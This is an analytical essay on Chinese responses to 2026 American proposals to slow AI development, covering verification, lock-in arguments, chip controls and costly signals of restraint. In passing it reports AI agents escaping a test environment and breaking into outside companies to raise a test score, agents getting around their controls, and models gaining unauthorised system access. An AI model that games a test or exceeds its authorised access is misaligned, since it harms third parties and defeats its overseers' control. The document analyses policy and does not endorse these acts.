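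They argue first that nobody could verify a pause. Missile silos are large and visible, but a company can train a model secretly in a private data centre, and outsiders can hardly detect a better algorithm. There is no agreed standard for checking compliance and no independent body to do it. In May 2026 the Pentagon arranged for eight technology firms to put their AI on its classified networks, which made some of the work even harder to observe. The researchers add that models change within months or weeks, much faster than governments can negotiate, and that thousands of smaller developers would remain outside any agreement.

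Anthropic's report agrees with much of this. Favaro and Clark wrote that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that a laboratory that kept going while others stopped could inherit the lead. They cited the INF Treaty of 1987 as proof that countries can build verification systems, but warned that such systems had taken decades to develop and that there was not that much time for AI. They therefore proposed verification research as the first step, and did not ask anyone to stop before compliance could be checked.

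Small developers are less of a problem for the proposal than the Fudan researchers suggest. Favaro and Clark wanted to bind only well-funded laboratories near the frontier, and most start-ups cannot afford to train models at that level. Such a pause could work for a while, but the longer it lasted, the more laboratories outside it might catch up.

The verification argument does expose a weakness in Anthropic's offer. A promise to stop once everyone can check everyone else commits the company to little if such checks never become possible. A company that had no wish to stop could make the same promise and continue without breaking it. What Favaro and Clark wrote is therefore weak evidence of Anthropic's intentions. Anthropic would have given stronger evidence by paying for verification research and opening its training runs to inspectors before its competitors did.

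This argument is also hard to reconcile with the charge that a pause would protect the leader. If nobody can detect cheating, Chinese laboratories could cheat as easily as American ones, and only those that complied would fall behind. The two arguments are consistent if one country can detect cheating much better than the other. Washington might have such an advantage, since it licenses many of the chips that China buys, but the Fudan researchers do not argue this.

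### The stock market listing

The second argument concerns the report's timing. In late May investors invested $65 billion in Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion. On 1 June the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and three days later it published the report. The Fudan researchers think that a reputation for safety sets Anthropic apart from its competitors and raises the company's value. They also point out that the report's figures can both frighten governments and impress investors, because they show how much Claude can do.

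They are probably right that the report helped to advertise Anthropic's products. But it also told investors that the company might stop developing its main product, which would be a strange thing for a firm to say if it cared only about its share price. Investors may not have taken this seriously, because a pause depended on competitors agreeing to it, which was unlikely. The share sale gave Anthropic a motive to seek publicity, but it does not show that the company invented the danger.

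The researchers' own timeline makes the coincidence less striking, because it shows that Anthropic was discussing AI's dangers before the week of its filing. Anthropic had published reports on the misuse of its models since August 2025, and in March 2026 it set up the institute that produced the June report. In May, Clark put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60%. The researchers treat all this as preparation for a campaign, which is possible, but a company that had been worried for some time would have acted similarly.

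They also wonder why Amodei, who had not signed the 2023 letter, supported a pause when his company was about to go public. But the letter called for laboratories to stop at once, while the 2026 report called for them to prepare a way of stopping together. Claude had also become far more capable in between. Amodei may have changed his mind because of the money or because of the evidence, and the fact that he did not sign the letter does not show which.

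On 9 June, five days after the report, Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The researchers saw this as inconsistent with a call to halt development, but it fit the actual proposal, because nobody else had stopped and no verification system existed. The release also meant that Anthropic had not yet given anything up, though by the reasoning of the Bayes example this is only slight evidence against its goodwill.

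### Work for American intelligence

The third argument is harder for Anthropic to answer. The Fudan researchers thought that a company could not persuasively ask the world to pause for safety while helping an intelligence agency attack other countries' computers. On 5 June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to help it use a model called Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* presumed that the targets were China and Iran.

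Anthropic could reply that it fears a loss of control over future models, whereas the NSA decides how to use an existing one. This position is coherent and might be sincere, but it gives China no reassurance, because a pause in development would leave the NSA free to use the models it already had. Beijing made a similar complaint about the 1963 test ban, which left existing arsenals in place.

The American government's actions in June gave Chinese readers more reason to see Anthropic and the state as connected. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers and disputed the government's reasoning. The Fudan researchers joked that President Trump and his commerce secretary had perhaps read the pause proposal closely and decided to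 act on it.

The order showed that Washington could control who used the models, and that Anthropic and the government disagreed, as they already had over military contracts. It was therefore more accurate to believe that a company's abilities are available to the state than that its proposals come from the state. Two days before Anthropic's report, the White House had issued an order on AI that favoured voluntary cooperation with companies over compulsory approval of new models. Trump's administration never endorsed a pause.

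### Barriers to new companies

The researchers' fourth argument is that a pause would make it harder for new companies to enter the market and so extend Anthropic's advantage. That depends on whether the pause is a ceiling or a freeze, and Anthropic did not say which it wanted. Favaro and Clark wrote that an agreement would have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes, but left all three questions open.

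A ceiling would reduce Anthropic's lead and help new companies, while a freeze would preserve the lead. In one sentence of the report, Favaro and Clark warned that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors catch up technologically", which suggests that they would not have welcomed a ceiling without conditions.

A Chinese laboratory could reasonably ask who would decide which actors were least cautious. Anthropic had also publicly supported strict export controls on advanced chips, as Cai Cuihong, the Fudan centre's deputy director, pointed out two months later in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). If the controls continued during a pause, American laboratories could collect chips that Chinese laboratories could not buy, and restart with a larger advantage. Anthropic's words and record therefore give the lock-in reading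 some support, although the proposal's text does not require lock-in.

Requiring several countries to stop together keeps the leader from losing its place by stopping alone, but it protects the rival only against the leader secretly breaking the agreement. To keep the rival from falling permanently behind, an agreement would also need to cover the level at which each side stops and what happens to the chips in the meantime.

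### Red lines as a safety narrative

The Fudan researchers described the June report as part of a "safety narrative" that they thought Anthropic had built to strengthen its market position. They also included in this narrative two acts that might otherwise count as restraint.

One was a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had supplied the American armed forces since 2025 but refused to let them use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked it to drop these limits, and it declined. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued and said the decision could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

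Another Fudan scholar, Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at the same centre, had taken these limits more seriously. In *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理*, a March interview with China Daily by Yang (2026), he said that current language models were too unreliable for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He wanted governments to agree on international red lines for military AI as soon as possible. His view does not contradict that of his colleagues, because he was mainly discussing whether the limits made sense, while they asked what Anthropic gained by announcing them.

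The refusal is stronger evidence of Anthropic's sincerity if a company that put advantage before safety would have been unlikely to do the same for publicity. A hypothetical Chinese analyst might start with a 30% probability that Anthropic puts safety first, and think that a company that did so would have an 80% chance of refusing the Pentagon. If a company that put advantage first would have only a 20% chance of refusing, because it would not risk billions for its image, the refusal raises the probability that Anthropic is sincere to 63%. If such a company would have a 60% chance of refusing, because its image was worth the risk, the probability rises only to 36%.

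The Fudan researchers assume something like the second case but do not estimate what the reputation was worth. Anthropic's valuation three months later shows that the dispute did not ruin the company, but its managers could not have been sure of this in February. Anthropic's claim that it might lose billions may also have been too high, since the company was trying to win a lawsuit.

The researchers are more convincing when they ask whom the limits protect. They cite Steven Murdoch, a professor at University College London, who told The Guardian that Anthropic defined safety rather narrowly. The rule on surveillance covers only Americans, and much foreign military and intelligence work falls outside both rules. A Chinese official could accept that Anthropic had made a real sacrifice on principle and still conclude that it did not make China safer.

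In April, Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic gave access to about 40 organisations, among them Microsoft, Google and Apple, and expanded the group to about 150 in June, including NATO. Restricting access limited the danger from criminals, but the NSA also used the model, according to Axios, so from Beijing it probably looked more like a weapon shared among allies than one put aside.

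The researchers' reasoning risks being circular. They treat the release of Fable 5 as evidence that Anthropic did not mean what it said, and the withholding of Mythos Preview as evidence that it was cultivating an image. If both releasing and withholding a model count against the company, neither can help an observer judge its motives. John Foster Dulles reasoned about Soviet troop cuts in much the same way.

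### Arguments borrowed from Americans

Much of the Fudan analysis repeats what Anthropic's critics in the United States were saying. None of its 24 references is Chinese. Eight come from Anthropic, and only one, a Financial Times article, comes from outside the United States. The researchers summarise the main critics as follows.

| Critic | Position | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Co-chair of Trump's council of science advisers | Anthropic wants the government to protect it from cheaper open-source models |
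| Sam Altman | Head of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor | Anthropic practises "fear-based marketing" |
| Gary Marcus | AI specialist | The report is a "bait and switch", because faster programming under human supervision is not recursive self-improvement |
| Yann LeCun | Former chief AI scientist at Meta | Current language models are far from being able to improve themselves |
| Holger Mueller | Technology analyst | Anthropic may want to freeze the competition or gain time for its own work |

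The lock-in argument comes mainly from Sacks and Mueller. Sacks had been arguing publicly with Clark since 2025, and Altman, whose remark predated the June report, competed with Anthropic for customers and investors. The Fudan researchers are much less suspicious of these critics' motives than of Anthropic's, though the critics' interests do not make them wrong.

Marcus and LeCun question whether the danger is close, not whether Anthropic wants to hold others back. Marcus is right that most of the evidence in the report concerned programming and experiments that people supervised. But Favaro and Clark had said that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and that people still chose the goals, so he was disputing their forecast more than showing that they had misled readers.

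American criticism can be especially persuasive abroad. Reactive devaluation may be stronger when the adversary's own citizens call its proposal self-serving. A Chinese analyst can also quote Sacks or Altman without seeming to repeat the government's line. Rivals can therefore find reasons for suspicion, sound or not, in the leader's domestic politics.

The Fudan researchers made some points that matter more to China than to Anthropic's American critics, particularly about the NSA and the narrow scope of the red lines. But they mostly described an advantage for Anthropic over other companies. They warned that a company-led pause could become a tool in the competition between states, but did not claim that Anthropic had designed its proposal to hold China back. Chinese state media made that accusation in September, after Amodei asked for a slowdown and tighter chip controls in the same essay.

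## The 2026 calls to slow AI development and Beijing's answer

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of American AI companies asked Washington to prepare the means to slow AI down. In September Dario Amodei asked the companies to begin slowing down, but only as far as they could without losing their lead over China, which he wanted the American government to help protect. Chinese officials and newspapers responded mostly to what he had said about China. On the same day, a Chinese standards body warned about one of the dangers that had alarmed him.

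### The employees' letter

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. The next day, thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

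The employees wanted to be able to slow AI development if it ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They worried mainly that companies might soon automate AI research, which would make progress much faster and harder to predict.

A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment. To score higher on a cybersecurity test, they had broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman then said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

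A Chinese reader had little reason to see the letter's request as a trap. The employees asked for an international effort, and the tools they wanted could serve any country. But the companies could endorse the request and go on training models as before, so the request, like Anthropic's report in June, was weak evidence that anyone would hold back.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September. In January he had argued that slowing AI was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*). Two things had since convinced him to call for slower progress, he wrote. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, and Hugging Face had been attacked. He feared that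 within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

The Fudan researchers had asked in June why Amodei had not signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. He answered in September that a pause made little sense then, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have learned much from them about preventing such behaviour. He thought that current models were far more useful to study, and that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

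Amodei did not ask companies to stop training models. He proposed three steps, which they and their governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company lets independent evaluators work inside it, with much the same access as employees. They check whether the company follows its own safety rules and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step whether or not others followed.
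2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they make unchecked progress. They would need government support for some of this, since competition law may forbid rivals to agree on how fast to develop their products.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can and with attention to how each side would verify compliance.

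For the third step, Amodei described four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. He compared the third level, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles. The article objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

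Puel called Anthropic's unilateral commitment modest. Evaluators might embarrass the company or slow some of its work, but Anthropic had not promised to slow down while its competitors kept their pace.

Amodei also set a limit on how far democracies should slow down. According to etnet's *Anthropic CEO籲AI放緩發展，惟美國須保持優勢* (2026), he did not want China to speed up while the United States slowed down, so he wanted the United States to keep as much of its lead as possible. That lead would give it room to slow down. To preserve it, he wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China and act against unauthorised distillation. He also wanted AI companies to protect their models better against theft.

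### How a slowdown would change the American lead

The best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the gap at six to seven months.

Suppose that both countries normally advance at the same pace, so that each makes one month's worth of progress in a month. If the United States slows to a fraction u of that pace and China moves at a fraction c, the American lead after T months is:

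lead = 6.5 − (c − u) × T

The next table applies this to a year in which China keeps its normal pace unless it has agreed to stop.

| What happens | Delay to American progress | American lead after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | None | 6.5 months |
| Both countries freeze for a year | 12 months | 6.5 months |
| The United States runs at half speed until its lead has shrunk to three months, then speeds up again | 3.5 months | 3 months |
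| The United States stops alone for a year | 12 months | None: China is 5.5 months ahead |

A joint freeze preserves America's lead, while a unilateral stop erases it in six and a half months. The slowdown Amodei wanted is closest to the third row. It would let China close part of the gap, so America would stay first but with a smaller lead.

The table also shows why Amodei might have wanted chip controls for safety reasons. If China does not slow down, the United States can delay its progress by at most six and a half months before losing first place. Amodei hoped for a year or two, which the United States could take without falling behind only if it had a longer lead or China slowed down.

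ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans so closely. With that lead, the United States could delay its progress by a year and still be slightly ahead. Chip controls and action against distillation would probably produce only part of that lead, because Chinese companies also learn from published research and from efficiency gains that American companies have already proved. Still, someone who wanted a long slowdown and feared a Chinese lead would have good reason to ask for both measures.

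But ChinaTalk also argues that Americans overestimate how far a slowdown would set them back. If American companies progress more slowly, Chinese companies have fewer new models and methods to copy. The United States also has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and each improvement takes several times more computing power than the last, so American companies could give up a large part of theirs and lose less ground than one might expect.

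Suppose China slows to three quarters of its normal pace when the United States slows to half. The United States could then stay at half speed for two years, gain Amodei's extra year, and still be half a month ahead. The three-quarters figure is an assumption, not ChinaTalk's estimate. If something like this is true, the United States has less need to tighten its controls before slowing down, and a Chinese reader has more reason to wonder why Amodei insisted on them.

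Both calculations assume that every month brings the same amount of progress. If American companies are already speeding up because AI does more of their research, the gap may grow even without new controls, and a measurement in months will soon be out of date.

### How Chinese officials and newspapers answered

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He objected to Amodei's warnings about China but not to slower development itself.

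A statement by the commerce ministry sounded harsher, but it was a reply to the American government. A few days before Amodei's essay, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese AI developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. The ministry called the claim groundless, said many companies used distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly on the AI industry.

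Chinese readers therefore saw Amodei's request for action on distillation just after the FBI's accusation. Willison notes that Anthropic had already called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" in July, shortly before the employees published their letter.

On 13 September a senior Chinese security official published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. The Global Times claimed in an editorial the same day that Amodei wanted to hold China back and "exclude China from the global AI governance system", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

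This charge is true of Amodei's second step, which covers only companies in democratic countries, but not of his third, since he wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". But The New Indian Express adds that he spent three paragraphs on chips and only one sentence on sharing AI incident data with Beijing. A Chinese editor could easily have concluded that he cared more about chip controls than about cooperation.

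China Daily compared the plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to The Straits Times. It also called the statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk a "coordinated play". Their companies compete fiercely, and Altman and Musk's quick agreement with Amodei does not show that the three planned their statements together. But the club comparison was fair, because the plan's second step calls for coordination among competitors.

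Even so, the editorial said China and the United States should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and welcomed the safety talks the two governments were planning. This is close to Amodei's third step. China Daily rejected the idea that American companies should decide the terms before China had a say.

Western readers also mistook who was speaking. Alberto attributed the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, but it came from the Global Times editorial. The editors of a state newspaper are unlikely to contradict Xi, but they can be much harsher than he would be. Treating their words as his is like treating Amodei's essay as American policy. The mistake fits Jervis's observation that people overestimate how coordinated other governments are.

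Amodei's language probably made cooperation harder. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, argued that China was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The writer, a freelance policy adviser, cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. On this view, Amodei may have offended the Chinese and made Americans less willing to accept his third step.

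### A leader that wants to stay ahead but finds it hard

The experts the Global Times interviewed saw the calls as both an attempt to lock in a lead and a sign of weakness. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said that a leader finding it harder to keep its advantage wants all its competitors to slow down. Qi reported that Ma thought the rapid improvement of Chinese models had made American companies nervous. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies that had invested heavily without gaining an overwhelming advantage.

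The two readings are compatible, since a leader has a strong reason to propose a freeze if it expects to lose its advantage and little reason otherwise. Ma's argument therefore depends on whether the American lead was shrinking. As evidence that it was, the article cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent.

That figure is compatible with a gap of six or seven months, because two models can have similar test scores even if one company took much longer to reach them. But China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Li's description also fits Anthropic badly, because Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought the company was winning the AI race and about to sell shares to the public.

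Ma also predicted that no company would slow down, because each wanted the others to slow down while it kept going. That is a reasonable guess about competing companies. Amodei had the same worry, and he proposed evaluators partly so that companies could check each other's promises. But if Ma is right, there would have been no slowdown to lock in anyone's lead.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under China's commerce ministry, offered a different explanation: Americans always assume other countries would treat them as they would treat others, so they expect any country that gets ahead to push them down. Zhou meant this as a criticism, but it makes Amodei look more frightened than greedy. His explanation closely resembles the security dilemma and implies that the United States might relax its controls if it became less afraid of China.

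Xin Qiang, a scholar of American studies at Fudan, gave the most careful version of the lock-in reading. According to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), he said that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages" or restrain other countries. He worried that American policymakers were so preoccupied with China that they might neglect safety, and he did not claim that the danger was invented. Many of the employees who signed the July letter could have shared his worry.

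### China's own warning

The safety framework China published on 14 September updated an earlier one. The Standardisation Administration of China wrote it under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework described a tendency towards recursive self-improvement in AI and called for vigilance over whether the technology's "speed and direction" might exceed human control. Government bodies seldom draft and approve such a document in two days, so it was probably not a response to Amodei.

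Because Chinese experts had independently described the risk of recursive self-improvement, Chinese officials could not easily claim that American companies had made it up. They could still object to Amodei's remedy, just as officials in 2025 had warned about AI's dangers while complaining of its use to maintain hegemony.

The framework is also relevant to whether China might one day agree to slow down. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model by researchers at the Catholic University of Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a leader and a laggard decide whether to race. Four situations can arise, depending on how far apart the two are, how much the winner gains, how much both lose if AI escapes control, and how sure they are that the prize exists.

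| Situation | What the players do or want |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat |
| Preemption | Both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it |

The article puts Amodei in the last situation, because he assumed that China would keep going and he wanted to shut it out with export controls. In the article's model, the laggard stops when it comes to expect a worse catastrophe, so chip controls might give the leader more time to wait but don't make the laggard want to stop. If the framework reflects growing fear of AI in Beijing, the two countries may be moving towards the second situation, in which the main obstacle is trust.

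A published framework is only weak evidence of such fear. Governments write about many risks without changing their policies, and China's leaders may still believe they can control the technology or that falling behind is more dangerous.

### The argument inside the United States

American politicians gave Chinese readers more reason to think the American lead mattered most. On 13 September President Donald Trump said he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins", though he accepted the need for some guardrails. The next day he called demands for government action to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said on 15 September that the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium.

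Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies to be accountable for what they built, but he too put the race with China first. If China took the lead, he said, "nothing else would matter". Amodei agreed that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China" and that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China did not slow down (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*).

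Amodei therefore agreed with Trump and Johnson that the United States should stay ahead, but disagreed with them about whether it could do so while slowing down. He may also have been proposing the only kind of slowdown that had a chance in Washington. By presenting the lead as a buffer for safety work, he could tell politicians who feared China that they would not have to choose between safety and staying ahead, though the same argument was bound to sound worse in Beijing.

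Some Westerners thought he had conceded too much to China. Leavy (2026) argued this in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published four days after the essay. Leavy and the Global Times each thought the plan favoured the other side. The text supported both readings, because the slowdown would have helped China and the controls would have hurt it. Their disagreement resembles reactive devaluation, but each may simply have given more weight to the part that worried them.

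Other American critics cared less about China than about who would be in charge. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern was genuine, but he did not want the head of the leading company to set the industry's speed. His suspicion resembles the Chinese one, but the advantage he had in mind was Anthropic's lead over other companies.

### Pauses that companies actually made

Two American companies had already paused some of their work while people argued about a slowdown. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to stop training its models for a time. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to part of its training. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after another agent got around its controls. The Wall Street Journal then reported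 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These pauses should have been more informative than any essay, because the companies gave up time and probably money without asking China for anything. As in the Bayes example of a leader that stops alone, the pauses count against the lock-in reading but do not clearly show goodwill, since the companies had lost control of their own agents and may have felt they had no choice.

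OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence of restraint, because the company had finished the model and could presumably have sold it. Still, a model that exceeds its instructions is also a faulty product, and a company might withhold it to avoid lawsuits or another embarrassing attack.

Qi's and Chen's mid-September articles in the Global Times did not mention the pauses that had already taken place. The omission matters most for Ma's claim that no company would really slow down, because OpenAI had already stopped some training by then. Ma could reply that a company that stops for two weeks to repair its security has not really slowed down, and the events of the summer would give that reply some support.

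Chen did report several of the incidents that had led to the pauses, listing four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. He also noted that OpenAI had rated its GPT-6 Astra model as a critical cybersecurity risk. Chen took these disclosures as evidence that AI systems were starting to go beyond their developers' intentions. Two days later, the same newspaper quoted Li's view that the companies were using runaway AI as an excuse. The incidents make Li's view harder to defend, because a company that wants a flattering excuse does not normally choose one that exposes it to investigations.

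### The summit and what followed

Before Trump and Xi met on 24 September, few people expected much cooperation. In *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, Bill suggested quarterly talks on risks that neither country could manage alone, such as accidental nuclear escalation and AI-assisted biological attacks, but doubted that politics would allow them. The two governments had held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

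On 25 September the United States announced a new dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. Beijing had therefore agreed to discuss the dangers of AI less than two weeks after it accused Amodei of fearmongering. As with the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, it was more willing to join an arrangement the two governments had made together than to endorse a plan from one side. China also gave up less by joining the dialogue, since it did not require either country to slow down.

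IFP, an American think tank, recommended using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. This work would test whether the agreement in principle extends to the details.

In a second essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the incident channel and reported that outside evaluators had begun working with Anthropic. He outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to audits and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

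His description of the third step had hardly softened. He wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. A full pause had been the highest level of cooperation in September, so a Chinese reader could reasonably ask whether it had ever been a serious offer.

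Amodei also thought Anthropic's lead was good for safety, because he hoped careful companies would attract the best staff and so push others to copy them. He said this worked better for a company in front, though being ahead also sped up the whole field. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic was racing to build superintelligence in order to set a good example. If Amodei sincerely believes that leading makes everyone safer, nobody can neatly separate his wish for safety from his wish to stay ahead. But almost any leader could use the same argument to justify its lead.

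### How well the lock-in reading fits

Amodei openly stated much of what his Chinese critics accused him of. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI", and he asked for controls to protect that lead. Anthropic had argued in a paper on two possible futures for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and should "not make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". Critics in Beijing could conclude from these statements alone that the plan would keep China in second place.

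They were less convincing when they treated safety as a disguise for locking in the American lead. That motive explains the chip controls well, but not the proposed slowdown. If Amodei had wanted only to preserve the lead, he could have asked for chip controls and action against distillation alone, as Anthropic had before. Trump was happy to keep racing, and a slowdown could only reduce the lead over China unless China agreed to slow down too.

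A suspicious reader could answer that the call for a slowdown was a way to gain public approval or restrain Anthropic's American competitors, and that the company never expected to carry it out. Amodei's refusal to slow down unilaterally is consistent with this reading but is not strong evidence for it, because a sincere company would also hesitate if it thought a less careful one would take its place.

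The plan could have been sincere and still unacceptable to China. In October, the American law professor Peter Salib argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China would not accept a deal on pacing that kept it permanently in second place. Amodei did not say when the controls would end, or what China could expect in return for slowing down. Until an American proposal answers those questions, Beijing can agree with what it says about recursive self-improvement and still have good reason to refuse.

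## Proposals for AI restraint that a rival could believe

Beijing could agree with Amodei about the dangers of AI and still doubt what the United States would do with its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, examines how Washington might ease that doubt. In their scenario, the United States keeps developing AI, perhaps until it gains a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it get its way in any dispute and hold that position indefinitely. It promises not to engage in "trampling", their term for using this power to threaten another state's survival. They do not cover slowing down, or proposals to avoid gaining such an advantage, for example by never building superintelligence.

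The promise is meant to prevent a war. A rival that expected the Americans to overpower it might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. It might attack even if a decisive advantage is technically impossible, as long as it believed the Americans could gain one. Patell and Guest therefore think reassurance would serve American interests and should not be seen as a favour to China.

### Four ways to put a price on a promise

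Any government can promise not to trample others, so Patell and Guest discuss four kinds of costly signal that could make the promise more believable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has also applied these four kinds to AI. The table combines examples from both sources.

| Signal | When the leader pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | Vowing in public to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
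| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does afterwards | Building large facilities for testing AI models |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres year after year |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Handing assets to a third party, which keeps them if the leader attacks |

Patell and Guest compared the signals in a simple game. The leader sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If it does not, the leader gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Suppose that a war would cost each side 10 points and that domination would cost the rival 200. Dominating the rival is worth 100 points to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. (These numbers are invented.)

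A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would accept up to 110, because avoiding the war would also let it dominate its rival. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore deter the restrained one too, so the rival learns nothing from seeing a leader accept one. Installment costs fail as signals for the same reason.

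Tying hands and reducible costs can work, because the leader loses more if it attacks. If the penalty for trampling is at least 100, even an aggressive leader has nothing to gain by it. Both types will then make the promise and keep it, so the rival can rely on it without knowing which type it faces.

Such a penalty is hard to find because voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action, which would make breaking the promise more politically damaging. The legislation would need careful wording. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, and an attack with AI-designed weapons might meet neither condition.

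### Future power and future leaders

A penalty also has to deter the leader even after the leader has become much more powerful. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI has multiplied. Other governments can normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate next time, but a country with a decisive advantage might not need their cooperation. Yoder saw a similar difficulty in judging China in the early 2000s. If the United States expects AI to make it far more powerful, its good behaviour today is weak evidence of what it will do later.

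Its intentions may change as well, because elections replace leaders and because great power can change the people who hold it. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. In their model, the rival refrains from attacking only if:

p ≤ c ÷ V

Here p is the probability that a restrained leading power becomes aggressive by the time it has its advantage, c is the rival's loss from a war, and V is its loss from being dominated. If those losses are 10 and 200, the rival can tolerate a probability of at most 5%. Even a president who intended to keep the promise could hardly guarantee that every successor would keep it too.

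This limit applies when the rival relies on the leader's good intentions. A penalty of 100 or more would also deter an aggressive leader, so a change of intentions would do no harm unless the new leaders valued dominance even more than that leader would. This is a good reason to seek penalties that work whoever is in office.

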